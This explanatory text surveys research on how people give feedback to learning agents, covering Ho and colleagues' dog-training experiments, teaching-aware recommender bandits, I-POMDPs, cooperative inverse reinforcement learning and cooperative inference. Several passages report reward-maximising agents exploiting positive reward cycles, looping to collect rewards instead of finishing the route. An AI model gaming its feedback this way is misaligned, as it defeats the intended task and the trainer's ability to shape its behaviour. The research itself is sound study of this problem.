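In each state, the agent adds up the probabilities of the policies that recommend each action, and takes the action with the highest total. For feedback f between −1 and 1, the likelihood is σ(2f) if the action was right and σ(−2f) if it was wrong. A biscuit (f = 1) therefore favours "right" by 7.4 to 1, and a word of praise (f = 0.5) by 2.7 to 1. Silence (f = 0) favours neither, so this agent, unlike I-SABL, learns nothing from it.

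When the task is a single action, such as pressing a lever, both agents learn the same thing from a reward. Ho and colleagues therefore used a task with several steps to tell them apart. A dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and should take two steps up and then two steps right to reach a house in the top right corner. The four squares off this route are a garden that it should stay out of.

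Suppose an owner gives +1 for every correct step, including any step out of the garden, and −1 for every wrong one. A dog that treats this feedback as a signal of which actions are correct will learn the route. A reward-maximising dog can get more reward by walking up, up and right, then down and down through the garden, and left to where it started. Each lap earns four rewards and two punishments, a net gain of 2, and the dog can repeat it forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, endless laps have a discounted return of about 4.1, compared with about 3.4 for going straight to the house.

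This is a *positive reward cycle*, a loop that earns the agent a net reward and returns it to where it started. Ho and colleagues prove that if the loop is worth more than following the target policy, a reward-maximising agent will not learn that policy from fixed feedback. An owner who expects her dog to maximise reward should therefore avoid such cycles, for example by rewarding intermediate steps less or punishing wrong steps more. An owner who uses feedback to signal the intended behaviour has no reason to worry about them.

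### How people taught the dog

In the first experiment, 39 people on Mechanical Turk (after one exclusion) gave feedback on 24 isolated steps, each by a different dog. They used a slider from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, no reaction and praise to treats (+1). They also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of reward and punishment to nothing. This let the researchers check for cycles that the participants would expect a dog to enjoy, and 36 of the 39 produced at least one. The six-step lap through the garden earned an average of +1.20.

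Fifteen participants mostly rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones, as the action-signalling model predicts. Sixteen rewarded the dog for being on the path at all, even when it was walking away from the house, which neither model predicted. The other eight gave more varied feedback. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found only one person whose feedback looked designed for a reward-maximising dog.

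One worry is that the slider mixed verbal feedback such as "bad dog", which sounds like communication, with physical feedback such as a shock, which sounds like reinforcement. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new people. Half used only physical feedback, such as a tap, a rub or a biscuit, and half used only scolding and praise. The results were almost identical, with 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group producing cycles.

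The second set of experiments followed one dog over time to test whether people reward every small success at first and remove the cycles once the dog has learned the route. In the first version, 37 people (after three exclusions) trained a dog over eight "game days". The dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did, walked the route perfectly on days six and seven, and took the lap through the garden on day eight. The lap still earned an average of +0.67. The second version had 41 participants and seven perfect days before the lap, which then earned +0.19, too little to distinguish from zero.

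That second result weakens the case somewhat, because given enough time people did reduce the gain from this cycle. But they did not make the cycle a net loss, though they easily could have. They still gave clear rewards for steps the dog had been getting right for a week. The advantage model predicts the direction of the change but not where it ended, since under that model a dog that always takes the right step should earn no praise for it.

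The same experiments support an assumption behind COACH. Each evening the participants rated the dog's ability, and in the first version their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. People can evidently judge an agent's current policy quite well from its actions, at least in a task this small. The participants judged the dog's improvement since the day before much less accurately, with a correlation of 0.44.

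The third set used agents that actually learned from the feedback. It consisted of three experiments, each with 180 people divided among six agents. Four agents maximised reward. They either learned by trial and error or planned with a map of the grid, and they started with either neutral or optimistic expectations. The other two were action-signalling agents with different priors over the target policy. In the first experiment the dog took a random step 20% of the time, and in the second it always followed what it had learned. The third replaced the dog with Alex, a muddy four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on the white carpet.

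Before the first of these experiments, Ho and colleagues showed in simulation that all six agents could learn the task within the ten days available. The simulated trainer gave the dog a large reward for reaching the house along the path and punished it for entering the garden or walking backwards.

The human participants taught all six agents to stay on the path, but were much better at getting the action-signalling agents to finish the route. The reward-maximising agents tended to stay on the path and collect rewards without going into the house. In the first experiment, the agents that planned with a map did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding and exploiting these reward cycles.

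People could see that the dog kept turning back and could have fixed this by cutting the rewards for steps along the path, but Ho and colleagues found no sign that they did. In the first experiment, rewards for these steps did not differ detectably between the action-signalling and reward-maximising agents (p = 0.86), and agents that planned with a map received slightly more than those that learned by trial and error. The second experiment also showed no overall difference, although people gave reward-maximising dogs slightly more for the steps nearest the house. In the third, feedback did not differ detectably between any of the agents.

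### Signalling without looking ahead

These experiments are strong evidence that people do not, by default, use rewards and punishments as incentives for an agent that wants to collect them, but much weaker evidence about whether people plan. In the action-signalling model, the probability of each piece of feedback is P(f | s, a, π*), which depends on the action the dog has just taken and the action the owner wanted, but not on how the dog learns or what it will do next. An owner can give this kind of feedback by comparing each step with the right one, without thinking about the next step.

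The trainer might still be planning her feedback to steer the dog. If she believes the dog learns from signals, praising right steps and scolding wrong ones is also a good way to get the behaviour she wants. The path task was designed to distinguish signals from incentives, and it mostly can't show whether a signal is honest or planned. To test that, researchers need cases where honest and planned feedback would differ, such as the click on *The Hobbit*.

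The experiment with bad, alright and good dogs comes a little closer to showing that people plan their feedback, because they praised a step that was not on the best route. An owner who was planning might do this to lure a bad dog off the green squares, and correct the detour later. But someone who was just pleased to see an improvement would give the same praise.

The feedback from the sixteen people who rewarded any step on the path is ambiguous in a similar way. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have planned to teach the dog first to stay on the path and then where to go. They may also have assumed that the dog already saw paths and gardens as different kinds of place, and used their feedback to tell it which kind was allowed.

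The participants in the third set of experiments could have been planning their feedback even though they failed to adapt it. A planning human would change feedback that had stopped working only if she realised why it wasn't working. Nobody told the participants how their agent learned, and they had ten short game days to find out. Someone who was sure that the dog understood praise as a signal could have planned every response and still kept rewarding it for walking in circles.

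## Feedback chosen for what the agent will do next

To recognise a planned answer, the agent needs an explicit model of the plan. Peltola and colleagues use the teaching MDP as this model, then use IRL to infer the human's goal from her answers. This is like inferring what a driver cares about from how she steers, except that the agent is the car and the human's answers are the steering.

### The human's decision problem

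The teaching MDP has the usual four parts:

| Part | In the teaching MDP | For the film user |
|---|---|---|
| State | The history h: all items and answers so far, plus the item now waiting for an answer | Every film and click so far, and *The Hobbit* on the screen |
| Action | The answer y | "Like" or "dislike" |
| Transition | The agent updates its estimate and picks the next item | The recommender learns from the click and suggests another film |
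| Reward | θ·x for each item x that the agent picks | How well each suggested film suits her |

The transition has two stages. First, the agent deterministically adds the answer to its data and updates its estimate. Then it picks the next item, which is random under Thompson sampling. Peltola and colleagues assume that the human knows the probability of each next item, although she can't know which one the agent will pick. If the agent's estimate summarizes everything it has learned, the estimate and the current item can replace the full history as the state.

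The reward is a property of the item, not of the human's answer. Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) build this distinction into their model in *Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems*, an earlier version of the same work. The human sees how good the item is and then decides what to tell the agent, which sees only her answer. The agent uses an MDP to approximate a person who has a rough idea of what effect her answers will have, and they don't expect anyone to simulate an MDP in her head.

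### When a false "yes" pays

Peltola and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 1. Each item has three features. The first is always 1, the second is largest for items near 0.2, and the third is largest for items near 0.8. The human's weights are θ = (−4, 4.5, 6.5), so her chance of a truthful "yes" peaks at about 62% near 0.2 and about 92% near 0.8, and drops almost to zero in between.

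The agent starts with no knowledge and first asks about item 6, which lies between the peaks. The chance that this item is relevant to her is only 0.06, so an honest human would almost certainly answer "no". But if she plans even one step ahead, the best answer is "yes". Item 6 is closer to 0.8 than to 0.2, so it has more in common with the items at the higher peak. Answering "yes" rather than "no" makes those items look better to the agent instead of worse, so it is more likely to ask about one of them next.

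A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, pointed out that a false answer can help only if the items share features. If they were independent, a false "yes" to item 6 would only bring back item 6. Another reviewer objected that Peltola and colleagues hadn't explained why false answers help or under what conditions, and they do not offer a general theory. They claim that honest answers can be worse when the number of questions is limited. Someone with thousands of questions ahead of her could tell the truth about item 6 and wait for the agent to find the higher peak.

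The same framework covers humans who care about something other than the next item. In another of Peltola and colleagues' examples, an agent learns to sort points into two classes. It starts with two labelled points and can ask for ten more labels from a pool of 60 points. It always asks about the point it is least sure of, which in this dataset keeps it away from the most useful points. A human who knows all the labels, and plans all ten answers to make the final classifier as accurate as possible, gives some wrong labels on purpose. These lead the agent to ask about more representative points, and it learns a better dividing line.

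That human is closer to an ordinary teacher, who wants the learner to end up with the right idea. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) describes a standard model of such teachers. The teacher picks an example with probability proportional to the learner's resulting belief in the right concept, raised to some power. To teach "even numbers", she would rather show 2, 18 and 202 than 2, 2 and 2, which might suggest the concept is just the number 2. If the first set leaves the learner 90% sure of the right concept and the second only 30% sure, she picks the first set over the second 75% of the time with a power of 1, and 90% of the time with a power of 2. This is again a softmax, with the logarithm of the learner's belief as the value. The film user, however, cares about the films she is shown and not about the recommender's beliefs.

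Steering a passive agent has a drawback, because the false answer stays in its data. In *Teaching to Learn*, Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2020) measure "manipulation" as the distance between the model a learner ends up with and the one it would have inferred on its own from the whole dataset. They prove that unless teaching can change the learner's way of drawing conclusions into one that would find the best model unaided, the teacher must either manipulate the learner or accept a worse result than was achievable. They give the inconsistent answers of Peltola and colleagues as one case. The designer of a film recommender faces this dilemma, even if "manipulation" sounds harsh for a user who wants better suggestions. One response is to build an agent that expects planned answers.

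### Working back from the answer

Let x_t be the current item. The value to the human of giving answer y is

Q(h, y; θ) = θ·x_t + E[ γ · θ·x_(t+1) + γ² · θ·x_(t+2) + … ]

where the average E runs over the items that the agent might pick after that answer, assuming that she also answers as well as possible later on. Peltola and colleagues use the softmax rule from Bayesian IRL to turn these values into probabilities:

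P(y | h, θ) = exp(β · Q(h, y; θ)) / [ exp(β · Q(h, yes; θ)) + exp(β · Q(h, no; θ)) ]

This likelihood replaces the passive σ(x·θ) in Bayes' rule.

The current item's reward θ·x_t is the same for both answers, so it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, exp(β · θ·x_t), and cancels out. When the woman decides what to click, *The Hobbit* is already on her screen, so her click can change only the later films.

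Now suppose that she looks one step ahead and that γ = 1. Write x̄_yes for the average next item after a "yes", with each item weighted by its probability, and x̄_no for the average after a "no". Dividing the top and the bottom of the fraction by the term for "yes" gives

P(yes | h, θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · θ·(x̄_yes − x̄_no))) = σ(β · θ·(x̄_yes − x̄_no))

The passive reading is logistic in the current item's score, while this one is logistic in the difference between two expected futures. Given x̄_yes and x̄_no, ordinary logistic regression can fit this second reading.

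If both answers lead to the same average item, the difference is zero and P(yes) is 50% whatever the user wants, so the agent learns nothing from her answer. A user asked to rate one last film before closing her account would probably just give her opinion, but the model predicts a random answer because it includes no preference for telling the truth.

The agent also can't learn from planned answers how much she likes items in general. In the ten-item example, the first feature is 1 for every item, so it is 1 in both averages and cancels in the difference. This matters little, because the agent only needs to know which item is best. β and θ also appear only as a product, so someone with weak preferences who plans carefully gives the same answers as someone with strong preferences who plans carelessly. Peltola and colleagues' 2018 version puts a prior on β and infers it together with θ, but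 when all the answers are planned, the data aren't enough to determine each separately.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked why the reward is the plain score θ·x. The main advantage is that, for a weighted sum, the average score of several items equals the score of the average item, so a single list of numbers, x̄_yes, can represent every item that might follow a "yes". If the reward were the probability σ(θ·x), the agent would have to score every possible next item separately for each θ. The plain score slightly distorts what she wants. In the ten-item example, raising the chance of a truthful "yes" from 2% to 6% counts as much as raising it from 62% to 85%, because both add 1.25 to the score.

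### Two items and two goals

The simplest case has two items, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1). The human either prefers item 1, with θ = (0.6, 0.4), or prefers item 2, with θ = (0.4, 0.6). The agent asks about item 1. She expects that after a "yes" it will pick item 1 next with probability 0.8, and after a "no" with probability 0.3. The averages are then

x̄_yes = 0.8 · (1, 0) + 0.2 · (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2)

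x̄_no = 0.3 · (1, 0) + 0.7 · (0, 1) = (0.3, 0.7)

and their difference is (0.5, −0.5). If she prefers item 1, a "yes" is worth 0.6 · 0.5 − 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.1 more to her than a "no". If she prefers item 2, it is worth 0.1 less. With β = 20, the two probabilities of a "yes" are σ(2) and σ(−2). For comparison, a passive agent could take 0.6 and 0.4 directly as the chances of a "yes" to item 1:

| Reading of the answer | P(yes) if she prefers item 1 | P(yes) if she prefers item 2 | Likelihood ratio |
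|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Planned | 88% | 12% | 7.4 |

If both agents start from even odds, one "yes" makes the passive agent 60% sure that she prefers item 1 and the teaching-aware agent 88% sure. The passive agent would need about five such answers to reach 88%.

An answer planned to steer the agent is stronger evidence of the human's preferences than an honest answer, because she has something at stake in it. When she answers honestly, she says "yes" slightly more often to an item she slightly prefers. But if her answer noticeably changes what the agent does next, and she chooses it carefully, even a slight preference determines her answer.

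But much of the gap comes from the choice of β. In this example the likelihood ratio for a "yes" is exp(0.1 · β), so at β = 4 it falls to about 1.5 and the planned answer is no more informative than the passive one. The ratio also shrinks if her answer makes little difference to which item she expects. If she expected item 1 with probability 0.75 after a "no", instead of 0.3, a "yes" would favour the first goal by only about 1.2 to 1, even at β = 20.

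A "yes" to an item can also be evidence against it. An online shop might stop showing a product once a customer says she likes it, because she has probably bought it. If a "yes" leads to item 1 with probability 0.3 and a "no" leads to it with probability 0.8, a customer who wants to keep seeing item 1 should say "no". A "yes" then favours item 2 by 7.4 to 1, whereas a passive agent would take it as evidence for item 1.

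### The agent's loop

The bandit that Peltola and colleagues build repeats the following steps:

1. It draws a random θ from its current posterior and asks about the item that is best under that draw. This is ordinary Thompson sampling.
2. It records the human's answer.
3. It imagines a passive agent with the same history, first as if the answer had been "yes" and then as if it had been "no". For each case it computes what the passive agent would believe and how likely that agent would be to pick each item next. This gives x̄_yes and x̄_no.
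4. It puts these averages into the planning likelihood and updates its own posterior for θ.

The agent therefore keeps its real estimate of what the human wants separate from the beliefs of the imaginary passive agent, which it uses only to predict what the human expects. After the human gives a false "yes" to item 6, the imaginary agent believes that she probably likes item 6, while the real agent infers that she probably wants something near the higher peak.

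In the two-item example, the agent can compute its posterior exactly because there are only two goals. In the 2018 version's word-search simulations, ten numbers describe each word, so θ has 11 weights, including one for the constant feature. Trying just ten values for each weight would mean checking 100 billion combinations, so the agent needs an approximation.

The 2019 paper uses the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution, or bell curve. The agent finds the θ with the highest posterior probability and centres the curve there. It then measures how sharply the logarithm of the posterior bends at that point. A sharp bend means nearby values are much less probable, so the curve should be narrow.

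For example, suppose θ is a single number whose prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent receives one passive "yes", which has probability σ(θ). The posterior peaks at θ = 0.40, and its curvature there gives a standard deviation of 0.90. θ is now probably positive, but the uncertainty about it has fallen only slightly. Under the one-step planning likelihood, the calculation is the same, with σ(β · θ·(x̄_yes − x̄_no)) in place of σ(θ). The 2018 version instead used variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a chosen family of distributions to fit the posterior as closely as possible.

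### What longer plans cost

Predicting the next item takes more computation than choosing it, even when the human looks only one step ahead. An agent needs only one random draw to choose an item by Thompson sampling, but to predict a Thompson sampler's choice, it needs the probability that each item will come out best under each of the two possible answers. No simple formula gives these probabilities, so Peltola and colleagues estimate them from many random draws.

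After each answer, the imaginary agent might pick any of K items, and each pick changes what it learns next, so a horizon of T steps allows K^T possible courses. This is why the planning reading seemed to need far more computation than the passive one.

The shortcut replaces the possible next items with one *virtual arm*, their weighted average. In the two-item example, the virtual arm after a "yes" is (0.8, 0.2), an item that doesn't exist. The agent pretends that the human will answer a question about this item next, updates the imaginary passive agent, and computes another average. The plan then branches only on the human's answers. If a plan of four answers starts with "yes", the three remaining answers give 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 courses. The number doubles with every further step, but at ten steps it is only 512.

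If the agent picks the highest-scoring item without any randomness, the average contains just one item and the shortcut is exact. Otherwise it is inexact, because with a virtual arm the user has to plan one answer for a mixture of films, such as a fantasy and a thriller. A real user sees the next film before she responds, so she can plan to say "yes" to a fantasy and "no" to a thriller.

Reusing the simulations also saves computation. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that standard Bayesian IRL may have to recalculate Q thousands of times. They instead start from Q and calculate the reward it implies. This takes much less computation, because getting the reward from Q takes one subtraction for each state and action, while getting Q from the reward requires planning through all the later steps. *Q-based Variational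 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds on the same idea.

Peltola and colleagues don't need this reversal, because the list of possible courses is short and doesn't depend on θ. The imaginary agent's actions after "yes, no, yes" depend on its data, not on the human's secret goal. The agent can therefore simulate each course once and store S, the discounted sum of the average items along it. The value of an answer is then approximately the highest θ·S among the courses that begin with that answer.

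For instance, suppose a plan runs for two steps without discounting, and the two courses that start with "yes" have the sums (1.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 1.1). If θ = (0.6, 0.4), their values are 1.10 and 0.98, so the human would follow the first course. If θ = (0.4, 0.6), the values are 0.90 and 1.02, so she would follow the second. The agent can test a thousand other values of θ with the same two sums without simulating again.

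### When the agent doesn't know whether she plans

People don't all plan, and someone who plans one answer may simply give her opinion in the next. Peltola and colleagues therefore also combine the two likelihoods into a mixture:

P(y | h, θ, α) = (1 − α) · P_passive(y | x_t, θ) + α · P_planning(y | h, θ)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 all of her answers are passive, at α = 1 they are all planned, and at values in between they are a mix. The agent starts with a uniform prior over α and learns α and θ together. It no longer has to assume that she is either passive or planning, which matters because treating a passive human as a planning one hurt the results considerably in the simulations.

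In the two-item example, the mixture starts at α = 0.5, halfway between the two readings. The probability of a "yes" is then 74% if she prefers item 1 and 26% if she prefers item 2, so a single "yes" makes the agent 74% sure that she prefers item 1.

The agent learns nothing about α from that first answer, because when it doesn't know her goal, "yes" and "no" are equally likely under both readings. It has to look for patterns across answers. A careful planner with a fixed goal is more consistent than someone whose opinion is only 60% likely to come out as a "yes". If the first answer is "yes" and the agent repeats the question while her expectations stay the same, a second "yes" raises the average estimate of α from 50% to 54%, and a "no" lowers it to 44%. Even ten "yes" answers in a row raise it only to about 75%.

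Learning whether a user plans is harder when the two readings of her feedback imply different goals. In the *Hobbit* example, a "like" was 88% likely from a thriller fan giving her opinion, and also 88% likely from a fantasy fan making a request. Under the mixture, this click changes neither the recommender's estimate of which genre she wants nor its estimate of whether she plans. The recommender learns only that she was probably planning if she wants fantasy and probably wasn't if she wants thrillers.

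The recommender needs to suggest a film for which a "like" indicates the same preference whether it is an opinion or a request. Suppose it next suggests a fantasy film that fantasy fans enjoy and thriller fans don't, and she clicks "like" again. With the same probabilities as before, this click favours fantasy by 88% to 12% either way. The recommender now assigns an 88% probability to her wanting fantasy, so her earlier click is more likely to have been a request, and the average estimate of α rises to about 60%.

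The Laplace approximation can make the agent badly overconfident before that second click arrives. Two quite different explanations fit the data equally well, so the posterior has two peaks, but the approximation is a bell curve with only one. An agent that centres the curve on one peak ignores the other explanation. With one-step planning and a fixed β, an agent that uses only the planning likelihood avoids this problem because its posterior has a single peak.

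### The simpler agent she has in mind

In all these models, the human expects a passive agent that takes her answers at face value, and she chooses her answers to steer it. The agent accounts for this steering, but she doesn't know that it does. Peltola and colleagues use only one level of this modelling, but they point out in the 2018 version that they could add another, with a human who knows that the agent is modelling her plans, and then any number of further levels.

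The human's predictions are therefore slightly wrong from the start, even if she understands passive agents perfectly. In the two-item example, she expects the agent to pick item 1 next with probability 80% after a "yes" and 30% after a "no". But an agent that starts from even odds and treats her answer as planned will be 88% sure that she prefers item 1 after a "yes", and 12% sure after a "no". Thompson sampling picks item 1 with those same probabilities, so the agent responds more strongly to both answers than she expects. This helps her when she gives the answer she intended and hurts her when she gives the wrong one by mistake.

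Robotics researchers use the same nesting. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a person and a robot who build a shape together out of blocks. They have stacked two blocks, and each has one left to place. The person goes first. One possible shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top. The team gains a point for each correct block and loses a point for each wrong one.

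Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot gives this only a 20% chance. She puts her block at the side. If the robot assumes she is acting as if she were alone, it expects her to do this every time for the side shape and half the time for the L, where the order doesn't matter. Its belief in the side shape rises to only 33%, so it puts its own block on top and spoils the shape. Being more careful wouldn't help her, because this robot's belief can't rise above 33%, however reliable it thinks she is.

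A robot that expects her to plan can do better. If she had wanted the L, putting her block on top would have been the better choice, because the literal robot would then have been sure of the L and most likely have finished it. Her putting it at the side is therefore evidence for the other shape. As in the teaching MDP, the log-odds of her choice are β times the difference in value between her two actions. With β = 5 for the person and β = 1 for the literal robot she imagines, the planning robot's belief in the side shape rises from 20% to 71%, and it puts its block in the right place.

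Her block is part of what they are building, unlike a click. It adds or subtracts a point no matter where the robot puts the other block, so the value of her action doesn't cancel out of the formula.

The inference also depends on her imagining a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. If she expected it always to choose what looked best, she would score zero for the side shape and two points for the L whichever block she placed, so her choice would reveal nothing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge this and keep some randomness in the imagined robot, so that even a small difference in its behaviour gives her a reason to prefer one action.

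## Human and agent as players who model each other

The planning human described so far expects a passive agent, but the agent she faces allows for her planning. She may notice this if, for example, one "like" changes her film page more than she expected. She can then start planning for the agent she really has, and the agent needs a new model of her plans. Stopping after one layer of modeling is therefore arbitrary, because she has all the same reasons to model the agent as it has to model her.

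In the earlier example with two items, an agent that allowed for the human's planning became 88% sure of her preference after one answer. Suppose she now learns how strongly this agent responds. Her answer matters more, so she chooses it more reliably, and an agent that models her new plan becomes 95% sure. Two more rounds of this adjustment raise the figure to 97% and then 98%, after which it barely changes. Her plan then fits the agent she actually has, and the agent's model of her plan is correct. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an *equilibrium*.

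Modeling the other player more deeply helps only if both players do it. If the human still expects the passive agent, her answer justifies only 88% certainty, so an agent that infers 95% from it is overconfident.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the player can't see the full state. The player keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. An ordinary POMDP doesn't represent other people separately, so their actions appear only as noise in the environment.

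*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) describes the *interactive POMDP*, or I-POMDP, in which each state combines a physical situation with a model of the other player. That model may be very simple, such as someone who acts at random, or it may include the other player's beliefs, goals and way of choosing actions.

For example, suppose two players face the same two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. A player gains 10 for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 for listening for a growl, which correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. If either player opens a door, the game places the tiger again at random. This makes earlier growls worthless, so each player needs to know whether the other has opened a door. A POMDP player can only give all old growls slightly less weight.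 An I-POMDP player can work out what the other has probably heard, predict when the other will open a door, and combine that prediction with any creak it hears from a door.

A player's *level* is the number of layers of modelling it uses. A level-0 player has beliefs only about the physical situation, which keeps the calculation from going on forever. A level-1 player also has beliefs about which level-0 player it faces, and a level-2 player has beliefs about players up to level 1.

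Three things make the method expensive:

- **Dimensionality.** The player needs a probability for every combination of a physical state and a model of the other player, and each model may contain a whole set of beliefs.
- **History.** The number of possible sequences of actions and observations grows exponentially with the planning horizon.
- **Nesting.** To predict a level-2 player, the agent must first solve the problems of the level-1 players that this player considers, and so on down. If each level considers M models, the number of POMDPs to solve grows like M to the power of the level. Ten models and three levels give about a thousand.

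Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce computation by replacing the full belief with a random sample of possible states and considering only a sample of likely future observations. Nesting still requires a lot of computation, because every sampled model of the other player needs its own sample. With 100 samples per level, two levels need 10,000 samples and three need a million.

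Woodward and Wood accepted these drawbacks when they proposed the I-POMDP as a general way to learn from a human teacher. Whatever the robot must learn, such as the steps of a task or the angle of a screwdriver, is a hidden part of the state. The teacher's words, gestures, gaze and rewards are observations. The robot tracks its own beliefs about the task and the teacher's beliefs, including her beliefs about the robot.

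Woodward and Wood expected useful conversation to follow without anyone programming it. For instance, if the teacher keeps explaining a step the robot already understands, the robot has a reason to interrupt and ask about another one. It may also glance at her occasionally so that she doesn't stop to check whether it is paying attention. These were predictions, not experimental results. They left open how deeply the models should be nested and which model should be at the lowest level.

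Peltola and colleagues later chose a shallow version. In I-POMDP terms, their teaching-aware agent is at level 1 and models a level-0 human. The human counts as level 0, even though she plans, because her teaching MDP treats the agent as part of the environment. The mixture model adds a second candidate model, a human who simply gives her opinion. Their problem also has no physical surroundings to track, which makes it much smaller than a general I-POMDP.

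Other papers number the same players differently:

| Player | Peltola and colleagues | Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | Milli and Dragan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human who ignores the agent's learning | Simple model below level 0 | H0 | Literal human |
| Agent that expects this human | Part of the environment | R1 | Literal robot |
| Human who plans for this agent | Level 0 | H2 | Pedagogic human |
| Agent that expects her to plan | Level 1 | R3 | Pedagogic robot |

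### A payoff that both players share

I-POMDPs also cover opponents with conflicting goals. A person who teaches an agent usually wants it to succeed, and this makes the problem easier. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two as a team with one payoff. Their model, also known as an *assistance game*, is a tuple ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. One of their examples has a human and a robot making office supplies:

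| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | Paperclips and staples made so far, and the round |
| A^H | The human's actions | Make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each |
| A^R | The agent's actions | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each |
| T | How actions change the state | New items join the stock |
| Θ | Possible goals | Any θ from 0 to 1, the value of a paperclip |
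| R | Reward for both players | θ per paperclip and 1 − θ per staple |
| P₀ | Starting probabilities, which both players know | Every θ is equally likely |
| γ | Discount factor | Plays no role with one turn each |

Only the human knows θ, but both players receive the same reward, so the agent has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it. The agent doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. For example, a robot that learns that someone wants coffee should bring her coffee, not want some itself.

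Suppose θ is 0.49, so she values staples slightly more. If she ignored the agent, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 in total, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. An agent that runs ordinary IRL would then conclude that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the agent concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the agent's.

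The same calculation shows that making one of each is best whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). A human who only demonstrated her preferences would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that acting as an expert isn't always the best response to an agent that expects an expert. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption behind IRL.

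If the agent learns that the human makes one of each for any θ near the middle, its best estimate of θ after seeing one of each is still 0.5, and its best action is still to make 50 of each. After seeing two staples, it still makes 90 staples. Neither player has a reason to change, so they have reached an equilibrium after one round of adjustment.

They also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which gave the robot little information about the rest of the map. A teaching demonstration visited several good areas, and the robot collected more of the available reward afterwards. The simulated teacher knew which learning algorithm the robot used, which few real users would know.

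### Repeating the inference until it settles

When the only aim is to communicate a goal, a short calculation finds the equilibrium. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017) defines *cooperative inference* by two linked equations, one for the learner and one for the teacher. With equal prior probabilities, Milli and Dragan write them in the following form, where d is a signal and k counts the rounds:

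P_k(θ | d) ∝ P_k(d | θ) for the agent

P_(k+1)(d | θ) ∝ P_k(θ | d) for the human

The agent rescales the human's probabilities so they sum to one for each signal. The human then rescales the agent's beliefs so they sum to one for each goal, and the process repeats.

In the earlier example, a robot wants to know whether it may walk on grass. Its literal human always takes the pavement if grass is forbidden, and takes it half the time if grass is allowed. When the robot sees her on the pavement, it therefore becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden.

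In the first round, she considers how the robot would interpret each route. If grass is allowed, the robot would give this goal a probability of 1 after seeing her on grass and ⅓ after seeing her on pavement. Dividing both by their sum gives 75% for grass and 25% for pavement. The robot's belief after seeing the pavement then becomes 1 / (1 + ¼), or 80%. The second round works the same way:

| | She takes grass if allowed | She takes pavement if allowed | Robot's belief that grass is forbidden after pavement |
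|---|---|---|---|
| Literal start | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Round 1 | 75% | 25% | 80% |
| Round 2 | 83% | 17% | 86% |

Nobody in this example walks on forbidden grass, so walking on grass always shows that it is allowed. As the number of rounds grows, the last column approaches 100%, and in the limit the choice between the two routes always shows whether the grass is allowed.

Mistakes prevent this. Suppose the literal human walks on forbidden grass 10% of the time. The rounds now settle with the robot 75% confident after either signal, whereas a literal robot would be 64% confident after seeing pavement and 83% after seeing grass. The recursion spreads the available information more evenly across the signals, but it doesn't make a careless person more careful. The softmax rule can, because under it people make fewer mistakes when more depends on the choice.

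Mathematicians call the alternating rescaling *Sinkhorn scaling*. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) uses it to compare models of teaching and conversation, and finds that those that stop after one or two steps are often far from the optimum. How much another layer adds depends on the problem. In the two-item example, the first layer produced most of the improvement, while the robot on the pavement could still gain 14 percentage points after two rounds.

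### From two recipes to a Minecraft house

Real collaboration takes many steps, and people can make mistakes at any of them. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) therefore combines the assistance game with a softmax model of the human. The agent updates its belief about θ from her choice probabilities, which depend on Q. But Q depends on the agent's next belief, because a better-informed agent gives better help. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find a solution that satisfies both conditions at every step.

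In a simulated kitchen, a human wants soup but the robot initially expects salad. When she pauses, the robot infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. A literal robot sees the same pause and keeps making salad. With four recipes and β = 5, a human and robot who planned for each other cooked the right meal 97% of the time, against 46% for a literal human and robot. At β = 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, because a human who acts almost at random can't signal much. In both cases the robot had the correct model of the simulated human.

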